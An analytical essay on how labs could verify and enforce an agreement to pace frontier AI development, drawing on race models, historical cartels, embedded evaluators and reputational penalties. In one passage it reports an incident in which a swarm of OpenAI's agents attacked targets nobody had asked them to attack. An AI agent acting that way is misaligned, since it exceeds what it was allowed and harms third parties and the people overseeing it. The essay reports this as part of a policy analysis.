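Nobody knows the true hazard, and the labs are unlikely to agree on an estimate. Putting each lab's own belief into Fudenberg and Koh's formulas gives a rough test of the effect of disagreement. The table uses the numbers from the example and changes only the constant hazard a lab believes in. Pacing is worth 0.40 throughout.

| Hazard the lab believes in | Value it puts on racing | Longest lag at which it would keep pacing |
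|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | None, it prefers racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | Any lag |

Suppose one lab puts the probability of disaster at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. Both still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, so an agreement is possible, but it has to satisfy the less worried lab, which would cheat if it could hide its progress for more than 0.09 units of time. That limit is about a seventh of what it was, even though one lab is as worried as before.

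If the less worried lab's estimate is 0.3, the agreement fails altogether. That lab values racing at 0.435 and will race whatever the other does. The worried lab can't make itself safer by staying behind, because the leader alone determines the risk. It therefore races too, even if it thinks disaster is three times as likely as its rival does. Evidence that moved the less worried lab from 0.3 to 0.6 would help an agreement far more than evidence that moved the worried lab from 0.9 to 2.

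Public statements give a rough idea of how divided the industry is. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive called the worries "made up" and that the Chinese authorities also dismissed them. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and isn't one of the parties whose restraint is being modeled. Even the labs whose leaders endorsed pacing may disagree, since an endorsement doesn't show whether a lab privately believes 0.3 or 0.9.

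Labs can also want different things because one is ahead of the other, even if they agree about how bad a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, with a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. In some cases the frontrunner pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and fears the catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The paper calls this outcome "subversion".

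### When a rival might never stop

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange and is mainly about what happens when neither firm can be sure the other would stop.

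In this model, stopping is permanent and only further development creates danger. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, they stop at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race forever, which makes disaster certain. If news travels fast enough, they always stop eventually, but they may overshoot slightly because each would prefer the other to stop first.

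Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. The name is a little unfair for present purposes, because a lab that sincerely saw no danger would act in the same way. The results depend on how much the firms trust each other:

- With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever.
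- With high trust, stopping at once is still an equilibrium, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust rises.

Faster monitoring can make things worse. In one example, a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, but the hazard is so severe that acting on that chance can still be worthwhile. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, it becomes possible for the firms to stop again.

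If a firm can confirm fairly soon that its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing until then, so neither firm keeps an agreement to stop simultaneously. A firm gains by stopping first and relying on the other to follow only if confirmation comes even faster. This pattern occurs in a narrow range of trust, roughly 7% to 12% in the example, so it is a weak argument against monitoring. But it suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring won't necessarily produce a modest improvement in cooperation.

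### More than two labs

When more labs compete, each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

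In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explained how this could be rational. A firm that drops out would still suffer if another firm caused a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. By the same reasoning, a lab's leaders could sincerely warn about AI while investing billions in it.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on the research share, set to maximize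 their joint payoff, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the improvement is only illustrative. The model is more informative about why racing raises the risk. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the extra hazard it creates, and each can improve its odds of winning the commercial prize by going faster. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk to competition for the prize, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. An agreement that makes labs more careful without making it less profitable to be first therefore leaves much of the problem in place. In Gan's model, the White House Accord doesn't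 slow the race at all, though its audits could still reduce risk.

### Whether labs should know how strong their rivals are

Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency conflicts with the best-known older result in this field. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

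In their model, each team has a level of ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

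With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 33% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% |

When the teams know the size of the lead, a close race is very dangerous. The weaker team could win by cutting its safety, so the stronger team cuts its own until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the weaker one. With a lead of 0.3, the stronger team's safety level falls to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close they are have less reason to cut safety that much.

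The conclusions differ mainly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. They can use information to judge how much safety they need to sacrifice to win, but they can't respond later to what other teams did. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms choose repeatedly, so they can respond to a breach when they learn of a rival's progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements harder to reach.

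Even in a single race, information isn't always harmful. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of everyone's ability can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and ability matters little. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, while one that learns it is far behind may lower the risk by giving up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

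Gan's model includes a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab would also bear the full hazard of its own research, because its findings would advance everyone. In the model, the labs then slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Real publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it too, so labs are unlikely to get the full benefit.

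For labs that want to keep their findings private, the best arrangement would reveal breaches quickly without revealing who is slightly ahead. A monitor could confirm that a lab had kept to an agreed limit without sharing its test scores. This is easier if the limit is on something like the size of a training run, because confirming that a lab is just below a capability limit reveals roughly how capable it is.

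## How a breach gets noticed

In practice, detection depends on several conditions, though the earlier calculations of the detection lag treated it as a single event. A cheater escapes if any one of them isn't met. The promise has to be precise enough that some conduct would clearly break it. Some sign of the breach has to reach the other parties, and they have to agree on what it means. Their finding then has to reach everyone who might act on it.

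### Promises precise enough to break

In the Paris Call, developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". If a signatory releases a powerful model that no outsider has tested, it can say that testing wasn't appropriate or that the risk was small. The text doesn't specify who decides, so nobody can prove that the company broke its commitment.

Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, made in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is easier to check. People could still argue about what "employee-like" covers, since an engineer and a receptionist don't see the same files. But if no evaluators arrive, or Anthropic closes their accounts after a month, it has broken its promise. A promise with a number in it would be even easier to check. For example, a lab could promise not to use a new model internally until a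 named evaluator has had it for ten working days.

Precise rules need constant maintenance, as the American sugar industry discovered. In December 1927, fourteen firms with nearly all of the country's cane sugar refining capacity founded the Sugar Institute, a trade association meant to stop them from secretly undercutting each other. Genesove and Mullin (1999), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, explain that the Institute never fixed prices or set quotas. It enforced rules of trade that made price cuts easier to detect. Much of what economists know about its meetings comes from Louis Placé, a vice president of the refiner McCahan, who wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on them. (He later claimed in court that he had regularly destroyed them.)

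Almost any term of a sale could hide a discount. A refiner could ship good sugar to a favoured customer and invoice it as water-damaged, so the Institute required full details of every sale of damaged sugar. It also regulated credit, storage, freight and delivery dates. The members even had to settle whether a 30-day contract ended on the thirtieth day or on the same date of the next month. When the Institute stopped refiners from storing sugar in customers' warehouses, some moved it to warehouses affiliated with brokers, and the Institute had to forbid that too.

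A cap on training runs would raise similar questions, such as whether three shorter runs that build on each other count as one, and whether the cap includes the computing power a lab uses to generate training data. Somebody would have to keep answering these, and the regular meetings under the White House Accord are the closest thing the labs have to a forum for that.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

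*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price drops unexpectedly, the firms can't tell whether someone has produced too much or demand has fallen.

If the firms ignored low prices, any of them could cheat without being punished, so they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all suspend the agreement and compete for a fixed number of periods, then return to it. With a suitable trigger and a long enough price war, no firm gains by cheating.

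Since nobody cheats, every firm can work out that weak demand caused the price war. They still have to fight it, because cheating would become profitable again if they excused bad luck. The punishment also has to be temporary, because a false alarm will eventually happen, and under a permanent punishment the first one would end the agreement.

The same logic applies to two labs with the earlier payoffs (3 per quarter each if both comply, 1 if both race, and 5 for cheating a compliant rival). Suppose that at the end of each quarter they may see a suspicious sign, such as a surprisingly strong release. The sign appears with probability p if both have complied and with a higher probability q if one has cheated. After a sign, both race for N quarters and then start again. With a discount factor d, this deters cheating if

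d(1 − d^N)(q − 2p) ≥ 1 − d.

False alarms count twice in this formula. They mean that an honest lab gets punished too, which weakens the incentive to be honest, and they make the agreement less valuable, so a cheater has less to lose. With d = 0.9, the results are:

| False alarm (p) | Alarm after a breach (q) | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of time spent racing | Average payoff per quarter |
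|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 2 quarters | 4% | 2.93 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 quarters | 33% | 2.46 |
| 10% | 30% | None is long enough | 100% | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the labs spend a third of their time racing even though neither ever cheats. If they raced forever after the first alarm, the average payoff would fall to 2.05. In the bottom row, the evidence is so poor that even a permanent race wouldn't deter a breach. If racing can cause a disaster, false alarms do much more harm than these payoffs show.

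#### The railway cartel

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested this theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a group of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The cartel, which was legal in the 1880s, set official rates and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. Porter used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain the rates. He rejected that explanation in favour of one in which the railways switched between cooperating and competing.

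Porter estimated that the railways cooperated in 246 of the 328 weeks, while the trade press reported cooperation in only 203. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) breaks both counts down by year. On Porter's count, cooperation lasted through all of 1880 but for only half of 1881 and half of 1885. It returned between these breakdowns, as the theory predicts. In Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication, rates were about 44% higher in the weeks that the press reported as cooperative, other things being equal.

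Cheating doesn't seem to have set off the price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's theory. He tested four possible warning signs based on individual railways' shares of the traffic, such as one railway carrying an unusually large share, and found little evidence that any of them started a price war. Mariuzzo and Walsh added data on grain prices and traced the price wars to unexpected movements in the New York grain market, so the railways were apparently punishing each other for bad forecasts.

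### Investigating before retaliating

John Murray Forbes, a railway president of the period, remarked that "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition" (epigraph to Ulen 1979, *A Critique of Cartel Theory*). The sugar refiners behaved as if they agreed. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, they could also meet every week and ask each other what had happened.

These meetings worked rather like a court. In March 1929, the refiner American accused its rival Federal of cutting prices by loading barges without charge. Federal answered that its contracts were "free on board", which literally includes loading. The free loading may have been a secret discount or an honest disagreement about the phrase, and a price war would not have settled which it was.

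On another occasion, an investigator for the Institute produced an invoice that appeared to show the refiner Godchaux selling to a forbidden broker. Placé examined the invoice and decided it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping. He still suspected Godchaux, but thought the firm too clever to be caught that way. The Institute notified the refiners of the apparent error.

When the evidence held up, the guilty firm usually confessed, made an excuse or blamed its broker, and then stopped, and the others typically took no further action. If a firm kept cheating or broke a rule openly, its rivals tended to copy the violation. For instance, they answered late deliveries with late deliveries and did not change their prices. A refiner threatened to have the whole code suspended only in the South, where firms were breaking many rules at once.

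A firm that retaliated on its own authority risked looking like a cheater itself. Godchaux once withdrew its permission for the Institute to audit its stocks until a rival, Colonial, stopped breaking the rules. The other refiners disapproved and told Godchaux to meet such competition openly. The episode also showed that the Institute could audit a member only while that member allowed it. Genesove and Mullin note that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has to audit its divisions.

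The refiners therefore let some cheating pass to avoid punishing innocent refiners, the opposite of what the firms in Green and Porter's model do. The agreement was still profitable. After the Institute began, the margin between refined and raw sugar prices rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds, which more than doubled the refiners' markup over cost as a share of price.

Labs could copy the Sugar Institute's investigations more safely than its leniency. A secret discount on a few barges of sugar did limited damage, and refiners could match a rival's announced price within minutes. One hidden training run, however, might decide who leads the AI industry, so labs would have to investigate quickly and could hardly accept an apology for a large violation. Labs that exchange information about each other's work would also face antitrust risks, since the Supreme Court outlawed most of the Institute's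 practices in 1936.

### A record that others consult

The refiners were few enough to fit in one room. In a larger group, a cheater can move on to someone who hasn't heard about the cheating. A medieval merchant, for example, could sell bad cloth to a stranger at a fair, go home and never meet him again.

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed how a judge with no power to force anyone could still keep such trade honest. Their "law merchant" hears disputes and keeps a list. Each deal goes as follows:

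1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated can complain, at some cost, but only if he consulted the record first.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages, which the cheater can pay or ignore.
5. The judge records any judgment that the cheater leaves unpaid.

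Merchants refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheater pays in order to stay in business. Everyone benefits when merchants check the record, because the boycott depends on it, but each merchant would rather save the fee. The rule about complaints gives them a reason to check, because a merchant who doesn't has no remedy if he is cheated. His partner knows this and will cheat him.

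The system can deter cheating even when cheating is worth much more than honesty. In Milgrom and colleagues' most extreme example, an honest deal is worth 1 and cheating is worth 7. Consulting the record costs a third, complaining costs 3, and half of any damages is lost in the transfer. The discount factor from one deal to the next is 0.9. A boycotted merchant loses two thirds on every future deal, which is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6 today. A judgment that costs the cheater 6 cancels his gain from cheating and is just worth paying to escape the boycott. The victim receives half of it, 3, which exactly covers the cost of complaining.

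The model is a good argument that a record could be enough, but the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, which partly inspired it, are poor evidence that one ever was. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) objects that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public courts. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the wider story of a medieval merchants' law a myth. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs imprisoned merchants caught cheating, so enforcement there involved force.

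Such a record could suit companies with secrets to protect, because it needs to show only whether each lab has left a finding against it unresolved. Getting labs to check it is harder. Labs don't trade with each other as merchants do, but they have safety research and warnings about vulnerabilities to share. An agreement could require each lab to check the record before sharing, and allow complaints only from labs that had done so.

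### What outsiders can see of a lab

Outsiders can test a model once a lab releases it. They can also read its system card, the document in which the lab describes the model's tests and known risks, though the lab chooses what goes in it. Labs sometimes have less control over whether outsiders learn of an incident. When a model breaks into another company's systems, for example, the victim may notice. In the incident that did most to persuade Amodei of the need for pacing, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation of it in August 2026.

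A pacing agreement would mostly restrict training runs and models that a lab uses only internally, and rivals can't normally see either. A surprisingly strong release may mean that a lab secretly exceeded the agreed limit, or only that its researchers had a good idea. The other labs would then be in much the same position as the railways, except that the evidence might arrive months after the breach.

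Even released models are becoming harder to assess. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could handle some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Labs would need tests that keep up with this growth to check a limit on capability, but not to check a limit on the size of a training run.

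### Evaluators inside the labs

An evaluator who works inside the company can see the internal models. In Amodei's proposal, a team from an organisation such as METR would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

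Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, because they might learn of a forbidden training run while it was still going on. They could also prevent false alarms, since an evaluator already inside a rival lab could check how large the training run behind a suspicious release had been. In the earlier table, the time lost to needless racing falls from 33% in the middle row to 4% in the top row.

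Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because a banking supervisor represents an authority that can act on what it finds.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had promised (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Altman had said in September that OpenAI would offer the same access. Amodei also credited the White House Accord with advocating "similar steps" across the industry, but the Accord, as reported, requires only an outside auditor or evaluator, not a permanent presence or employee-like access. Amodei now wants legislation on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators, presumably because he doesn't expect every lab to volunteer.

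#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows some of what a monitor can do with inside access. Anthropic gave METR internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders could hardly have established this from public releases alone. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic's August risk report, concluding that it understated the acceleration.

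But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR could assess the evidence and its conclusion became public, but rival labs couldn't check the reasoning behind it.

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but it also had no agreed limit to check that estimate against, because no agreement among the labs specified how fast was too fast. Anthropic's own safety policy does set a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company made this determination itself, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

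### Trade secrets and verification

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Evidence about how AI speeds up a lab's research could teach competitors to speed up their own, and a check meant to slow the race would then accelerate it. But a lab in breach would give the same reason, and readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the redactions hide a breach.

One response is to keep the evidence private and publish only the verdict, as the judge does in Milgrom and colleagues' model. The other labs then have to trust the judge. Milgrom and colleagues considered whether a judge would extort money from honest merchants by threatening false judgments. They found that he can have good reason not to, because merchants who refuse to pay also stop consulting him, and he loses their fees. They thought it would be harder to stop a guilty merchant from bribing the judge to hide a real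 judgment.

Even without a bribe, an evaluator may be tempted to go easy on a lab, because it needs the lab's permission to work there and may not be invited back after an embarrassing report. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report suggests that this pressure isn't overwhelming, but it would probably be greater if the finding were a breach that released every rival from its own promises. The labs could reduce the pressure by choosing evaluators jointly and appointing them for fixed terms, so that no lab could dismiss its own. They could also inspect one another, as nuclear operators do, but then the inspectors would work for the companies a lab most wants to keep its secrets from.

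Labs could also agree in advance on a short list of facts that no one may redact. It might include the size of the largest training run, the date each new model was first used internally, and whether evaluators received the access they were promised. These facts would give competitors some information, but much less than a description of a lab's methods would. The Sugar Institute made a similar compromise when it collected confidential figures from each refiner and circulated only the industry totals.

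Labs sometimes publish revealing numbers when no agreement requires it. In November 2026, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its base models predict text they haven't seen. METR calculated from it that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Voluntary disclosure like this helps outsiders, but a lab can stop at any time, and would be especially likely to if it had just broken a promise.

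For material that has to stay secret, the most useful safeguard would be to give someone other than the lab the final say. An evaluator who has read everything could have the right to publish one sentence stating whether the redacted part contains evidence of a breach.

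## Reputation with customers, staff and investors

A publicly known breach doesn't hurt a lab until somebody responds to it. Customers who trust the lab less may pay less or leave, employees may resign, and investors may sell. They would be acting in their own interest, so nobody needs to persuade them to carry out a threat.

Customers, staff and investors will react to a lab breaking a safety commitment only if the breach affects something they care about. The lab also needs to have something to lose from their reaction.

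### What a trusted firm has to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much that has to be. They assumed that no court enforces a firm's promises about quality, that its managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and that buyers share information freely. In their model, if the firm cheats one customer, all of them know by the next period and never again buy anything from it that they can't inspect first.

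The threat of losing customers isn't always enough to keep a firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price falls to the cost of production, so an honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs and loses nothing when its customers leave. Cheating, however, brings at least one period of profit. The firm keeps its promise only if buyers pay a premium for trusted goods and the present value of that extra profit exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

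Suppose a lab sells its service by the year. Serving each customer costs $100 with the promised safety work and $80 without it, and customers can't tell the difference when they buy. The interest rate is 10%. At a price of $100, an honest lab earns nothing per customer and a cheat earns $20. At $102, an honest lab earns $2 a year forever, while a cheat earns $22 at the end of the first year and nothing afterwards. Both are worth $20 today, so $102 is the lowest price at which the lab keeps its promise.

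The premium is small because these customers are so well informed. If they took three years to discover the cheating, it would have to be $6.62. But the number of customers who leave matters much more. Suppose they all find out after a year, only some of them mind, and the lab goes on serving the others at the lower cost:

| Customers who leave after a breach | Premium needed to keep the lab honest |
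|---|---|
| All | $2 |
| Half | $24 |
| A quarter | $68 |
| A tenth | $200 |

If only a tenth of customers would leave over a broken safety commitment, the lab stays honest only if it can charge at least three times its costs. Otherwise it does better to break the commitment and keep the customers who don't care.

A firm also has something to lose if it has made investments it couldn't recover, such as years of advertising a brand name. Klein and Leffler argued that customers can therefore reasonably take heavy advertising as a sign that a firm will deliver what it promised. A lab's spending on computing power is a weaker guarantee, because the lab could sell the chips or rent them out if its customers left.

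Expected profits count as well as current ones, so a lab that is losing money today may still have a lot at stake. But the prospect of enormous profits also makes cheating more tempting if a lab expects to win them that way.

### Fraud costs more trust than pollution does

Economists usually measure a reputational penalty through the share price. They take the fall in a company's market value when news of its misconduct comes out, adjust for movements in the wider market, and subtract the fines and damages it will have to pay. The remainder is their estimate of the penalty.

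*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated how much market value companies lost when they were caught publishing false accounts. It covered all 585 enforcement actions that US federal agencies, mainly the Securities and Exchange Commission, began for this offence from 1978 to 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was the market correcting for the false figures, and 9% of it was expected legal penalties. The other two thirds was lost reputation, which was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

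The penalty was larger for companies that relied more on informal understandings with the people they dealt with, as Klein and Leffler's theory suggests. But lost reputation is estimated as a remainder, so it includes the effect of any other bad news that came out at the same time. The sample also contains only companies that the authorities caught.

The results for pollution were very different. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that polluters lost market value, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% on the first reports of an allegation and 1.58% on formal charges. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, excluding those that first came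 to light at settlement, about a fifth of the loss was reputational, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The likely explanation is that polluters mostly harm people they don't do business with. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the research, gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, who don't buy electroplating, but it doesn't make the plating any worse for the company's customers.

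#### A cleaner comparison from Britain

Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides who suffers. American cases also tend to come out in stages over several years, so it is hard to tell which news moved the share price. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of both problems by studying breaches of British financial rules between 2001 and 2011. The regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally made nothing public until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so the market usually learned everything in one announcement.

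Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements and kept the 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked, gave the full penalty and did not coincide with other news. Share prices fell by an average of 2.62% over three days in the 26 cases where the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products. They rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24% in the 14 cases where the company had wronged outsiders, for instance by failing to check for money laundering. The size of the fines doesn't explain the difference, since fines were slightly larger for harm to outsiders.

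Fourteen cases is a small sample, and most of the 40 companies were financial firms. When Armour and colleagues added back the less clean cases, for a total of 80, the average fall for wrongs to customers and investors shrank to 1.32%, and the shares of companies that had wronged outsiders still didn't fall.

Attitudes to pollution may have changed since the early studies. Flammer (2013) found that share prices of US listed companies fell significantly on news of environmentally irresponsible behaviour between 1980 and 2009, and that outside pressure on companies to behave well had grown dramatically. But investors also sell when they expect a fine, so a falling price isn't by itself evidence of lost trust. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 study with more recent data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the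 part of the fall attributed to reputation was still insignificant.

In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders, presumably because the market penalizes such harm so little. For most of the labs' safety promises, no regulator can add to the market's penalty.

### A risk that customers can't escape by leaving

Customers have little incentive to punish a lab for risking an AI catastrophe. As with pollution, the harm would fall on everyone, including the lab's customers and investors, so a customer who switched to a safer lab would still be exposed to it.

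Suppose a lab secretly skips the tests that would show whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A customer who finds out and moves to a more careful lab is no safer, because an epidemic would reach that lab's customers too. Losing one account would hardly affect the careless lab. If skipping the tests made the model cheaper or got it out sooner, the customer would also lose that benefit by leaving. By contrast, a company that buys contaminated food for its canteen protects its own staff by changing supplier.

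Investors have more at stake, because a disaster could wipe out the company. But they would weigh that against the profit from going faster. If a breach raises the chance of ruin from zero to 1%, and makes the company worth 3% more if it survives, its shares become about 2% more valuable. Harm to people outside the company affects that calculation only through any damages the company might have to pay.

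Some AI risks do fall on a lab's customers. If an agent deletes a customer's files or leaks its data, the customer has a strong reason to leave. An agent that breaks into a stranger's systems is an intermediate case. The victim may have no dealings with the lab, but customers might wonder what the agent could do to their own systems.

Dishonesty also worries customers more than carelessness towards strangers does. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine mention an argument that when a polluter falsifies documents, its customers may doubt the quality of its products. Similarly, a lab that lied about its safety tests might also be lying about how it handles customers' data. A lab that openly drops a promise gives customers less reason for suspicion, even if the danger to the public is the same.

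This suggests that labs would have more to lose by breaking safety promises if they made them to people who can react. A lab could write its testing commitments into contracts with large customers, or into the documents it gives investors. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A false statement there could wrong investors, which would make it much more like false accounting than like pollution.

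It would also be a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the promise would no longer depend on reputation alone. The large penalties in both the American fraud study and the British one came with official action against the company. Investors had good reason to believe the authorities, who could demand documents. If a newspaper reported that a lab had exceeded a training limit and the lab denied it, the report might have much less effect. A joint statement from evaluators with access to the lab's records would probably come closer to the effect of official action.

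### The labs' record

Customers can react to a broken promise only if they can tell it was broken, which is difficult for the 2023 White House commitments, the oldest of the labs' joint pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used public documents to answer them for all 16 companies that eventually signed. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

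The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' trade body, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Membership may have encouraged higher scores, or large AI developers may have more staff to write reports.

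These scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, which may differ from what they did. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their model weights, but some of those barely develop models, and others may have had good security they preferred not to describe. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

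Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attributed to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues blamed part of the problem on the pledge, which made nobody responsible for checking whether companies kept it or for informing the public. They suggested that companies report publicly, six months after making such a commitment, on what they had done about each part.

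#### Grades and retreats

More recently, a panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese lab DeepSeek all failed. The grades combine technical risk assessment with factors such as governance and transparency, and eWeek cautioned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

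The panel's comments on pausing are more worrying than its grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The 2024 Seoul pledge included a promise to stop if a model's risks exceeded the company's own thresholds. But a company that rewrites its policy before reaching a threshold may never technically break that promise, so there may be no single moment when customers learn of a breach.

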